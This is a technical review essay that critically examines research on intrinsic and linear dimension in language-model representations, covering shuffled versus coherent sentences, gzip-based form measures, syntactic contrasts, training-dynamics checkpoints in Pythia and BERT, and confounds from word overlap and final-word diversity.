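The collapse also depends on length. For five-word sentences such as "The plumber feeds the whale", the gap between coherent and shuffled ID was close to zero, and it widened as sentences got longer. The appendix implies that shuffling slightly raised ID for five-word sentences in six of the nine models, although it also describes the collapse as occurring at every length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a short coherent sentence is about as complex as the same words shuffled.

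That is a problem for the view that the collapse measures the loss of meaning, because "The plumber feeds the whale" has a compositional meaning too. The view could still hold if shuffling doesn't destroy the meaning of such a short sentence. In this grammar people act on animals and never the reverse, so the words "feeds", "whale" and "plumber" are enough to work out what happened, whereas a reader of a shuffled 17-word sentence couldn't tell which of the two people was Norwegian. But if some shuffled sentences remain interpretable, shuffled sentences aren't a clean example of form without meaning.

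### Does ID encode meaning and linear dimension form?

Lee and colleagues conclude that ID reflects the complexity of meaning and linear dimension reflects the complexity of form. The idea comes from work by Stefano Recanatesi and colleagues (2021) on networks that learn by prediction. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, such a network has to represent a wide variety of inputs and outputs, which spreads its representations over many linear directions. It also has to extract the hidden variables that help it predict, which compresses those representations onto a surface of low ID. Shuffling makes the inputs more varied, so linear dimension should rise. It also removes sentence meaning, so ID should fall if Lee and colleagues' interpretation is right.

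The account doesn't by itself predict that jumbling text lowers its ID, though, and it could also have explained a rise. If extracting hidden variables compresses the representations, then text with no hidden variables to extract might be compressed less and have a higher ID. Predicting a fall requires the sensible assumption that a meaningful sentence gives the model many features to represent and a jumbled one few, and that this difference affects ID more than the compression does.

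The other support for the form–meaning reading comes from data compression. Lee and colleagues estimated each dataset's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate it. That length can't be computed exactly, so they used the dataset's size after compression with gzip, which shortens a file by replacing repeated strings. Because gzip doesn't use the text's meaning, they treated the compressed size as a measure of form and expected it to track linear dimension but not ID.

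They measure agreement with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the paper's main table, the ρ between gzip size and linear dimension is 0.86 to 0.96 for five of the seven Pythia models. The ρ between gzip size and ID is −0.20 to 0.05 for all seven.

The 160-million-parameter model was one of the exceptions for linear dimension, with a ρ of −0.50. A few of its coordinates take extremely large values. On shuffled text, these coordinates contribute so much of the variance that fewer than 50 components account for 99% of it in the middle layers. Raising the threshold to 99.9% weakened the effect. The number of components in this model therefore depended more on those few coordinates than on the form of the text.

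### Why a correlation near zero is misleading

The correlations for ID can be low even if ID tracks form perfectly within each kind of text, so they don't show that ID is unrelated to form. Giving words more freedom to combine raises both gzip size and ID, but shuffling raises gzip size and lowers ID. These effects push the correlation in opposite directions when it is computed over all eight datasets together.

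The table below shows two hypothetical cases, with datasets ranked from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest). In both, every shuffled set has a larger gzip size than every coherent set. In case A, every shuffled set also has a lower ID than every coherent set. In case B, the coherent set with k = 4 has the lowest ID.

| Dataset | gzip rank | ID rank, case A | ID rank, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, k = 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
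| Coherent, k = 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coherent, k = 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Coherent, k = 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Shuffled, k = 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Shuffled, k = 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Shuffled, k = 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Shuffled, k = 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

For n datasets without ties, ρ = 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each dataset's ranks by ID and by gzip size. In case A the two ranks differ by 4 for all eight datasets, so S is 8 × 16 = 128 and ρ is 1 − 768/504 = −0.52. In case B, S is 84 and ρ is 0. But in both cases ID and gzip size rank the four coherent sets in the same order, and also the four shuffled sets, so ρ is 1 within each group.

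Lee and colleagues report exactly this ordering within the groups. We would therefore expect near-zero correlations like theirs from a measure that tracks surface variety within both the coherent and the shuffled sets but drops when the words are shuffled. The drop is a real difference between ID and linear dimension, but the gzip analysis mostly restates it. Reporting ρ separately for coherent and shuffled text would have made this clear.

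The paper's figures for ID also differ between tables. For the same 17-word grammar, an appendix table gives 0.48 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the main table has 0.01, and 0.14 for the 410-million-parameter model, where the main table has −0.05. Both captions describe the results as averages over layers, but the appendix table probably averages the dimensions over layers and then computes one correlation, while the main table averages a separate correlation for each layer. A single ρ computed from eight datasets without ties must be a multiple of 1/42. All the appendix figures for this grammar are, to rounding, but main-table figures such as 0.01 and 0.04 aren't. Neither table gives a significant correlation for ID, but 0.48 is well above zero, and a test with eight datasets has little power.

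When Lee and colleagues pooled the grammars of all lengths, ID did correlate with gzip size. In the three models they plot, ρ was between 0.5 and 0.6 and statistically significant, compared with at least 0.9 for linear dimension. But datasets with longer sentences have both larger gzip sizes and higher ID, so length alone could produce much of ID's correlation with gzip size.

As a measure of form, gzip also overstates the complexity of shuffled sentences. Choosing one of 50 options takes about 5.6 bits, so a coherent sentence with k = 1 takes about 68 bits to specify. A shuffled sentence with k = 4 takes 17 bits for its three choices and about 46 for the order of its words, or 63 in total. The shuffled set therefore has slightly lower Kolmogorov complexity. Gzip doesn't reflect this because shuffling separates the coupled words and breaks up the repeated strings that gzip compresses. The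 close match between gzip size and linear dimension therefore shows that linear dimension follows the repetition of local word strings, which is narrower than form in general.

### The same freedom with a different structure

A better test of whether ID responds to structure would keep the sentences grammatical and change as few words as possible. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, came close to this. (Emily Cheng worked on both studies, and the later one describes the coupling result cautiously, as a correlation between ID and n-gram diversity.) They compared pairs of sentence types that linguists and psychologists already regard as simpler and more complex:

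| Contrast | Simpler | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination or subordination | The blacksmith is babbling **and** the politicians are doubting **and** … | The blacksmith is babbling **that** the politicians are doubting **that** … |
| Right-branching or centre-embedding | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting |
| Clear or ambiguous attachment | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold |

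The coordinated clauses stand side by side, while each subordinate clause sits inside the one before it. In the centre-embedded sentence, a clause separates "potters" from its verb, "were waiting". In the ambiguous sentence, either the friend or the mother could have given birth. For the first two contrasts, Baroni and colleagues generated 50,000 matched pairs and split them into five sets of 10,000, and for the third they had five sets of 2,176. They ran TwoNN on last-token representations from six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

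Baroni and colleagues described where in a model the differences appeared relative to a peak in ID. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues had found that, when models process ordinary text, ID rises to this peak in the middle layers and then falls. The peak coincides with the layers where information needed for harder linguistic tasks first becomes available. Baroni and colleagues found the peak in all six models with 100-word passages from Wikipedia. They also trained classifiers on the representations to detect, for example, whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. The results were noisy, but accuracy tended to be highest in the layers of the peak.

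The contrast between coordination and subordination produced the most consistent result. The two ID curves overlapped in the early layers, apart from some fluctuation, and separated around the ID peak or just before it. In Qwen, they separated considerably earlier. After the curves separated, subordination had the higher ID. The difference was clear for sentences with four clauses, weaker for three, and absent or very small for two. Coordination still had the lower ID when "or" replaced "and".

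Centre-embedding raised ID earlier, mostly before the peak. After the peak, the curves merged, and in four of the six models the right-branching sentences ended up with higher ID. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because the last token of a right-branching sentence belongs to its subordinate clause. Ambiguous attachment had a higher ID across most layers, but the difference was small and not linked to any particular stage.

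A follow-up on relative clauses is weaker support for the centre-embedding result than it appears, because either of two problems with its sentences could affect the ID of the last token. It found higher ID for sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" than for supposedly simpler ones like "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters". The method that generated the simpler sentences kept the original verb form, and three of their five printed examples contain an agreement error, such as "The blacksmith that were relaxing". The simpler sentences also end in a noun, while the others end in a participle.

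The comparison of "and" with "that" is much better controlled. Both versions have the same nouns and verbs in the same positions, the same final word, and the same number of free choices, yet their ID differs. A higher ID therefore doesn't always mean that words combine more freely. It can also mean that the model processes the same combinations differently, which is closer to what the form–meaning reading requires.

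Two further experiments support the idea that the models process the two kinds of sentence differently. In the first, Baroni and colleagues found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one version of the dataset, then checked how close the counterparts of those two sentences were in the other version. In five models, from around the peak onwards, neighbours among the subordinated sentences predicted neighbours among the coordinated ones better than the reverse. This makes sense if the subordinated sentences contain additional information, such as what the blacksmith is babbling.

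In the second experiment, they removed one layer at a time and recorded how often the model's next-word prediction stayed the same. In four of the six models, removing layers at the ID peak disrupted predictions especially after subordinated sentences. This links those layers to the models' behaviour on these sentences, but it doesn't show that the layers matter because their ID is high.

Predictability could also explain the differences in ID. The more complex version of each contrast was less predictable for all six models. For Pythia, the average surprisal per token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token) was 4.77 for coordination and 5.14 for subordination. The difference in surprisal was smallest for attachment ambiguity, where the difference in ID was also small. ID might therefore partly reflect how unusual a sentence is. It can't simply rise with surprisal,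 since shuffled sentences have lower ID than coherent ones and presumably much higher surprisal. But four clauses joined by "that" are rarer in ordinary writing than four joined by "and", and ruling out an effect of rarity would require comparing sentences that are equally predictable for the model.

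## How does dimension change during training, and does the change coincide with new abilities?

All the models discussed so far had finished training, so measuring them can't show when their representations of sentences began to differ from those of jumbled words. To find out when this happens, Lee and colleagues measured dimension at checkpoints saved during the training of three Pythia models (410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and compared it with the models' scores on standard tests.

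### The fall in ID before step 1,000

For the sentences whose words combine most freely (k = 1), intrinsic dimension (ID) fell sharply before step 1,000 in all three models. It then changed by different amounts in different layers, and by the end of training it varied widely between layers. Scores on seven benchmarks began to rise around step 1,000.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Using common sense to work out what an ambiguous pronoun or other expression refers to |
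| LogiQA | Logical reasoning, with multiple-choice questions from exams for people |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry, physics and other sciences |
| ARC Easy | Simpler grade-school science questions |
| ARC Challenge | Grade-school science questions that need more reasoning |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects and everyday tasks |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage from the passage as a whole |

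Lee and colleagues left out an eighth test, the one WinoGrande is based on, because biases in its questions may let models guess the answers. None of the seven tests they used isolates whether a model can handle new word combinations. For example, a model could pick the right answer to a science question because that answer often appears near the words in the question. LAMBADA comes closest, since the missing word depends on the sentences before it, but it mainly tests whether a model can use information from a long passage.

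The match in timing is approximate. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and Lee and colleagues don't report a statistic for how closely the ID and score curves line up.

A bigger problem for claim (c) is that the fall isn't specific to meaningful sentences. Lee and colleagues found a similar transition when they shuffled the words, used 17-word extracts from the Pile, or measured linear dimension instead of ID. They describe it as a general property of how the models process language. That makes it a plausible marker of a turning point in training, but if representations of jumbled words and of sentences change at the same time, we can't conclude from the change that the model has learned to combine the words of a sentence.

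### When word order begins to affect ID

Lee and colleagues get a more specific signal by comparing the datasets with k = 1 and k = 4. ID is already higher for k = 1 at the start of training, whether or not the words are in order, so the higher ID in trained models isn't by itself evidence of learning.

During training, the gap for coherent sentences persists and settles at about 25 in models of different sizes, but the gap for shuffled sentences shrinks to a low value around step 1,000 in every model. Lee and colleagues point out that this onset of shuffling collapse comes just before the sharp rise in benchmark scores, and they take it as a sign that the model has started to extract meaning.

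Only one of the gaps shrank, which is better evidence than the overall fall in ID. The coherent and shuffled sentences go through the same checkpoint, so a change that lowered every ID by the same amount would have left all the gaps unchanged.

A proportional change could still explain part of the narrowing. For example, the shuffled datasets for k = 1 and k = 4 might start with IDs of 40 and 20, and both might fall by three quarters, to 10 and 5. The gap would shrink from 20 to 5, although the first ID would still be twice the second. Shuffling collapse lowers the ID of shuffled text as a whole, so some of the narrowing is probably proportional. Reporting the ratio of the two IDs as well as their difference would show how much.

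At each checkpoint, Lee and colleagues correlated the ID of the eight datasets with their gzip-compressed size, separately for each layer. Slightly before step 1,000, the correlations in different layers converged on about 0.5, then spread out again.

A correlation of 0.5 is close to what we would get if ID depended on k but not on word order. The coherent and shuffled versions of each dataset would then tie, giving ID ranks of 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 from k = 4 to k = 1. With the gzip ranks from the earlier hypothetical cases (1 to 4 for the coherent sets and 5 to 8 for the shuffled ones), the correlation is 20/√(42 × 40), or 0.49. Other rankings can produce the same value, so this is only suggestive. But it is consistent with free combination raising ID equally for sentences and jumbled words until just before step 1,000, when their IDs begin to separate.

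Lee and colleagues report no such transition for linear dimension, which they see as support for their form–meaning interpretation. But by the end of training, shuffling also weakens the effect of coupling on linear dimension. ID seems to be distinctive because the difference appears suddenly, near step 1,000.

At that point, the models have evidently started to process ordered and jumbled words differently. Understanding sentences would cause this, but so would learning which words usually follow which.

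### Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

The main precedent for this work is *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), in which Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked how BERT learned grammar. BERT is an older kind of language model that learns by predicting a hidden 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. The researchers trained it three times on books and Wikipedia, each time from a different random starting point.

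Chen and colleagues studied the model's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes weights that determine how much the other words contribute to a word's new vector. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they took the best head for each type of relation and calculated how often these heads linked a word to the right partner in 1,000 newspaper articles.

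They tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They also tested the model on GLUE, a collection of more general language tasks, after training it further on each one.

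To date the changes, they looked for the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. For a score f at step t and a chosen interval Δ, this is the t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If the score were 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 at three successive checkpoints, the value at the middle one would be 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11. A rule like this lets researchers compare the timing of different curves without judging plots by eye.

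The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. GLUE scores improved as syntactic attention rose, but scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, only began rising quickly in the second part of the drop. Chen and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension, which fell for most of training. It fell steeply just before syntactic attention appeared, rose until BLiMP scores began their quick rise, and then started falling again.

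When an ability seems to emerge therefore depends on the test. General scores improved when ID was near its low point, as Lee and colleagues also saw in Pythia, but grammar scores improved sharply only after ID had risen again. If Pythia learned in the same order, using its benchmark scores to date the emergence of grammar would give too early a date.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether syntactic attention mattered. They added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words, which suppressed the pattern, or rewarded it, which promoted the pattern. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs of each version:

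| Version of BERT | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Syntactic attention promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. A general decline in the model's performance doesn't seem to explain this, because the version with promoted syntactic attention had a much higher loss and still scored 0.74 on BLiMP. The timing also supports a causal link. When Chen and colleagues changed when syntactic attention appeared by temporarily suppressing it, grammar scores still rose after it appeared.

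This is good evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, contributes to learning grammar. It doesn't show that the pattern is indispensable, because the suppressed model still did better than guessing. Across 25 separately trained copies of BERT, the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with grammar scores on BLiMP.

Chen and colleagues report ID only for the ordinary model, so we don't know whether suppressing syntactic attention removed the temporary rise in ID. If the rise had disappeared along with the improvement in grammar, the case for using ID as a signal would be much stronger. Although grammar is closer to composition than general knowledge is, BLiMP doesn't test whether a model can work out the meaning of a new combination of words. For example, choosing "themselves" over "himself" requires only matching the pronoun to "patients".

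The suppressed model's loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, even though its grammar never improved suddenly. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that makes more use of distant words. A model can therefore improve abruptly in ways that have little to do with grammar, and a measure that responds to abrupt changes in general might not distinguish these from improvements in grammar.

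### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the linear dimension of representations throughout training. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The research institute AI2 trained the OLMo-2 models on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and computed RankMe and the eigenvalue decay rate, α, from the last token's vectors in the last layer.

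They found three phases. At first the representations collapsed onto a few directions, perhaps partly because the learning rate was still rising. RankMe then grew by a factor of two to three. Finally it fell as variance became concentrated in the leading directions. The phases came in the same order in both model families, regardless of the dataset, the number of texts or their length. Intermediate layers went through the same phases. OLMo-2 7B may have gone through a further expansion and compression late in its much longer training run.

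To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple n-gram model. To predict the next token, the n-gram model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching run had at most four tokens in 72% of cases and at most five in 89%.

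Li and colleagues then used Spearman's ρ to measure how well the two models' probabilities for the correct answers agreed. In Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, agreement rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end. It then levelled off or fell slightly during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases, but accuracy on TriviaQA improved mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range word statistics while RankMe rises and learn to use longer contexts while it falls.

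The second half of that conclusion is less certain. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge as well as the ability to use a whole question, so scores could rise late just because the model has read more facts by then. Agreement with the n-gram model is also only an indirect measure of whether a model relies on n-grams. An n-gram model based on a huge amount of text often predicts the next token correctly, so any model that gets better at prediction will tend to agree with it more, whether or not it relies on n-grams.

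Even so, the result affects how to interpret what happens near step 1,000 in Pythia. Lee and colleagues included SciQ among their seven benchmarks, and Li and colleagues found that SciQ scores were already improving while the model's predictions were moving closer to n-gram statistics. An early rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has begun to learn compositional structure.

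Li and colleagues also correlated SciQ accuracy with their two measures across checkpoints. The correlation with RankMe ranged from −0.62 to −0.89 in six models, and the correlation with α ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, so higher accuracy generally went with more concentrated variance. During the expansion, however, accuracy improved while RankMe was rising, and a single correlation for each model doesn't reflect that difference. A rise or fall in RankMe between two checkpoints therefore isn't enough by itself to tell whether the model improved.

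The very small p-values also overstate the evidence. Those for Pythia are consistent with a test that treats about 20 checkpoints as independent. But neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent, and any two quantities that each drift in one direction for most of training will correlate strongly.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether RankMe reflects what the model needs to answer SciQ questions. Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the representations of the trained models. In Pythia 1B, SciQ accuracy hardly changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten directions reduced it to 0.225, which is no better than guessing among four options. They take this as a reason to use measures that cover all the directions, such as RankMe. However, the directions with the most variance usually influence RankMe the most, so RankMe could change a great deal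 without any effect on accuracy.

The direction of change also varies in the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Li and colleagues tracked RankMe in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and then from people's preferences between answers. It fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program confirmed were correct. After that stage, the model solved more maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each one, but fewer when it had 256.

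### A toy model with the same phases

Li and colleagues built a much simpler system to study why the phases occur. It assigns each input *x* to a class, just as a language model chooses the next token from its vocabulary. It turns the input into a short vector, *f* = θ*x*, then multiplies this by a matrix of weights, *W*, to give each class a score. As in a language model, training adjusts θ and *W* to raise the probability of the correct class.

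The system goes through all three phases if it meets two conditions. Some classes must be much more common than others, as some words are in real text. There must also be a bottleneck, meaning that *f* has too few dimensions to give each class its own direction.

Training first separates the common classes, because they account for most of the errors. The vectors for these classes then spread out as the predictions become more confident, so RankMe rises. The rare classes begin to separate later, when no unused directions are left, so the system reuses existing directions, especially the strongest one. Variance then becomes more concentrated and RankMe falls.

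The mathematics explains only part of this. Under some simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the strength σ of each direction changes at the rate

dσ/dt = η*g*σ,

where η is the learning rate and *g* measures how strongly the remaining errors push along that direction. (The variance along a direction is proportional to σ².) Strong directions therefore grow faster in absolute terms. But if *g* were the same for two directions with strengths of 2 and 1, they would grow to 4 and 2, and then to 8 and 4. Their shares of the variance would stay at 80% and 20%, and RankMe wouldn't change. Compression requires *g* to be larger for the stronger direction. In the simulation, the strongest direction does pull ahead after about 200 steps, but the equation alone doesn't imply that it must.

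Li and colleagues ran several controls. When all classes were equally common, the compression phase disappeared and RankMe kept growing. The same happened when they relaxed the bottleneck by giving *f* three dimensions for four classes. When they trained the system to minimise squared error instead of the loss that language models use, RankMe grew quickly and then levelled off.

For claim (c), the toy model's most important feature is its simplifying assumption that all inputs are at right angles to each other, so no two have anything in common. No words recur in different combinations, so there is nothing to compose. The model still goes through collapse, expansion and compression, which shows that linear dimension can rise and fall without any compositional learning. The phases may have a different cause in Pythia, which is nonlinear and learns from real sentences, and Li and colleagues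 acknowledge that their evidence on language models is mostly correlational.

### The three studies on one timeline

The table lists the main events in order of training step and converts the steps to tokens. It includes only one observation from Li and colleagues because they plot their later phases without stating the steps at which each phase begins and ends.

| Model | Event | Steps | Tokens read |
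|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M to 6.9B | ID falls sharply, shuffling collapse begins, and benchmark scores start to rise | About 1,000 | About 2.1 billion |
| OLMo-2 7B | The model is still in the first phase and produces repetitive text | 1,000 | At most 4.3 billion |
| BERT with syntactic attention suppressed | Loss drops suddenly without a sudden gain in grammar | About 6,000 | About 0.8 billion |
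| Ordinary BERT | Syntactic attention appears, ID rises, and then grammar scores take off | 20,000–30,000 | 2.6–3.9 billion |

The BERT figures assume 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, as Chen and colleagues describe. With these settings, 100,000 steps would use 13.1 billion tokens, although the paper's table gives 13 million. The OLMo-2 figure is an upper limit, based on a run of about 4 trillion tokens over at least 920,000 steps.

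The changes in BERT came 20 to 30 times later than those in Pythia when measured in training steps, but after less than twice as many tokens. Both kinds of model changed after reading two to four billion tokens, but this similarity may be a coincidence, because Pythia learns to predict every token it reads, while BERT predicts only 15% of them. By the time it changed, BERT had made only about 0.4 to 0.6 billion predictions, compared with about 2.1 billion for Pythia.

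The studies agree more closely on the order of events. In all three, dimension falls early and then recovers to some extent, although in Pythia the recovery in ID differs between layers. In both BERT and Pythia, general test scores start to improve around the time dimension is lowest. This gives claim (b) some support, at least for the start of learning.

Beyond that, the measurements are too different to combine. Lee and colleagues applied TwoNN to every layer, using the last token of 17-word artificial sentences that ended with one of 50 job names. Chen and colleagues applied it to the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of each input, using text like BERT's training data. They also based neighbour distances on the angle between vectors, which ignores vector length. Schulte and Rügamer found that vector length and neighbour distances follow similar patterns across layers,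 so the two versions of TwoNN might give different results even for the same representations.

Li and colleagues used a different kind of measure, RankMe, and longer texts that could end in almost any word. They mostly measured the last layer, whose vectors the model uses directly to predict the next token. A larger RankMe there might mean that the model's predictions had become more varied, which wouldn't necessarily affect the ID of artificial sentences in a middle layer.

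Lee et al. and Li et al. both studied Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B. Computing TwoNN and RankMe on the same sentences and layers of these models would show whether the recovery in intrinsic dimension after step 1,000 and the expansion in linear dimension are the same event.

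## Could word statistics or the training schedule produce the same signal?

Lee and colleagues take the split between sentences and jumbled words near step 1,000 as a sign that the model has started to extract meaning, but there are more mundane explanations. Some concern the test sentences, which overlap with one another and end in particular words. Others concern how Pythia's developers trained and saved the models, or the simpler things a model learns early.

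### How many words neighbouring sentences share

Coupling affects the distances that TwoNN uses, because it changes how many words a sentence is likely to share with its nearest neighbours.

Compare one sentence in the k = 1 dataset with another picked at random. Each of the 12 slots matches with a probability of 1/50, so the chance of exactly j matches is

C(12, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(12−j),

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j slots out of 12. Multiplying this by the 9,999 other sentences in the sample gives about 216 that share two words with the first sentence, 15 that share three, 0.7 that share four and 0.02 that share five. The chance that at least one of them shares four or more is 1 − e^(−0.70), or about a half. So the closest match typically shares three or four words.

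When k = 4, each sentence is three blocks of four words, and a block matches either completely or not at all. The same calculation gives about 12 other sentences that share exactly two blocks with the first, and 0.08 that share all three. The closest match therefore typically shares eight words.

A hypothetical model that only records which words a sentence contains shows how this could affect ID. It gives each word its own vector, all of the same length and at right angles to each other, and represents a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors. The distance between two sentences is then proportional to the square root of the number of slots in which they differ.

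At k = 1, lowering the minimum number of shared words from four to three increases the expected number of neighbours from 0.70 to 15.4, a factor of 22, but increases the distance by only 6%, from √8 to √9. TwoNN assumes that the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r^ID, so growth this fast requires an ID of just over 50. At k = 4, going from two shared blocks to one multiplies the number of neighbours by 50, but the distance also grows by 41%, from √4 to √8, so the required ID is only about 11.

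| k | Words shared with the closest match (average) | ID implied by the word-list model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 53 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 17 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 11 |

A list of words alone therefore puts the four datasets in the order Lee and colleagues found. It also gives an ID gap of about 42 between k = 1 and k = 4. They measured a gap of about 25, so word overlap could account for all of it. This would explain why ID falls by 25 when the degrees of freedom fall by only 9. However, the implied IDs are growth rates in an idealised model, and TwoNN would probably give a smaller gap because it underestimates high dimensions.

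The untrained models already show the same ordering, which supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues attribute the early ordering to an inductive bias, a tendency built into the architecture. They think that by the end of training, the ordering instead reflects learned features of meaning.

Their best evidence for that change is the shuffled text. Shuffling keeps the same words in each sentence, so the word-list model predicts the same gap between k = 1 and k = 4 for shuffled sentences as for coherent ones. In the trained models, the gap for shuffled text is much smaller. So once training is under way, overlap between lists of words can't be the whole explanation, though overlap between strings of words still could be. At k = 4, a sentence and its closest match share two runs of four words in the same places, and shuffling breaks up both runs. A model that had learned to respond to word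 strings could therefore lose most of the gap without ever representing meaning.

Word overlap is mainly a problem for claim (a). ID does rise when words combine more freely, as the claim says, but this may be because the sentences then have less in common, which would raise ID in almost any representation that records the words. Baroni and colleagues kept the nouns and verbs the same when they compared clauses joined by "and" with clauses joined by "that", so the contrast suggests that overlap isn't the only influence on ID. Overlap doesn't directly threaten claim (b), because the test sentences are the same at every checkpoint.

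Duplicate sentences also complicate the k = 4 case. There are 125,000 possible sentences, so the 50 million pairs in a sample should include about 400 duplicates, each of which makes r₁ zero. Lee and colleagues don't explain how their code handles them. A single infinite ratio would reduce the maximum-likelihood estimate to zero, which they would surely have noticed, so the code probably discards some points.

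If the analysis drops the largest 10% of ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, it would remove all the infinite ones, because only about 8% of the sentences have a duplicate. But the line-fitting method would then place the largest remaining ratio at the 90th percentile, when it is above the 97th percentile of the ordinary ratios. This would make the estimate for k = 4 about a fifth too low and exaggerate the effect of coupling. Shuffled text wouldn't have this problem, because two copies of a sentence almost never end up in the same random order. This problem would also largely disappear if the template has 13 slots, as printed, and the extra one varies freely. The template would then allow 6.25 million sentences at k = 4, and the dataset would contain about 8 duplicate pairs, although a sentence and its closest match would still typically share eight words.

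### How the last word affects ID

Shuffling also changes which words come last, and Osman and colleagues show that this can greatly affect ID. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, nouns had a higher ID than prepositions in nearly every layer when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues instead used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher ID. The higher ID of nouns in the first sample therefore may not mean that the model represents them in a richer way.

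To isolate the effect of lexical diversity, they took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia and cut each one off at a noun in the fourth sentence, so that the noun was the last word the model read. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages, ranging from one in which every passage ended in the same noun to one in which every passage ended in a different noun. The text before the noun varied in all eleven.

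They estimated ID with GRIDE, using each passage's s-th and (s/2)-th nearest neighbours, for values of s from 16 to 512. (Osman and colleagues call this neighbourhood scale k, but it has nothing to do with the coupling factor.)

What GRIDE measures depends on whether a passage's neighbours end in the same noun. If there are N passages and n different nouns, each noun has m = N/n passages. A word's vectors in different contexts tend to be closer to each other than to the vectors of other words. When s is less than m, both neighbours can therefore end in the same noun as the original passage, and the estimate describes how that noun's vector varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. When s/2 is at least m, both neighbours must end in other nouns, so the estimate describes how the nouns are arranged relative to each other. This is the global regime. For values of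 s between m and 2m, only the nearer neighbour can end in the same noun. The transition therefore begins when s = m, or equivalently when

n = N/s.

For 10,000 passages and s = 128, the transition begins at 78 nouns. Osman and colleagues compared nouns and prepositions at this scale. If their samples were also 10,000 passages each, there were about 4 examples per noun and 230 per preposition on average. In that case, the noun estimate reflected how different nouns are arranged, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected how individual prepositions vary with context, so the difference in ID was weak evidence about parts of speech.

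The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the data at all six scales. When Osman and colleagues plotted ID against s/m, the results for different scales fell on a single curve. In seven other models, including four sizes of Pythia, the transition also occurred where they predicted. It also appeared in Qwen3-8B when they used a different estimator or a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

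They directly checked the assumption about clustering. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a passage's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same noun as the passage. In the last layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most diverse datasets, which is still far above chance.

Datasets with more distinct nouns have higher ID in the global regime, up to a ceiling, but lower ID in the local regime. The local decrease may occur because there are fewer examples of each noun, so the sample captures less of the variation around it.

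Lee and colleagues' coherent and shuffled sentences differ in this respect. Their coherent 17-word sentences all end in one of 50 job names, with about 200 sentences for each. A shuffled sentence can end in any of its words, so each of roughly 650 content words comes last in only about 12 sentences. TwoNN compares the first and second neighbours, so s = 2, and the transition for 10,000 sentences would begin at 5,000 different final words. Both kinds of text have far fewer, so both should be in the local regime, where more different final words mean lower ID. Shuffling would then lower ID even if meaning had no effect on it.

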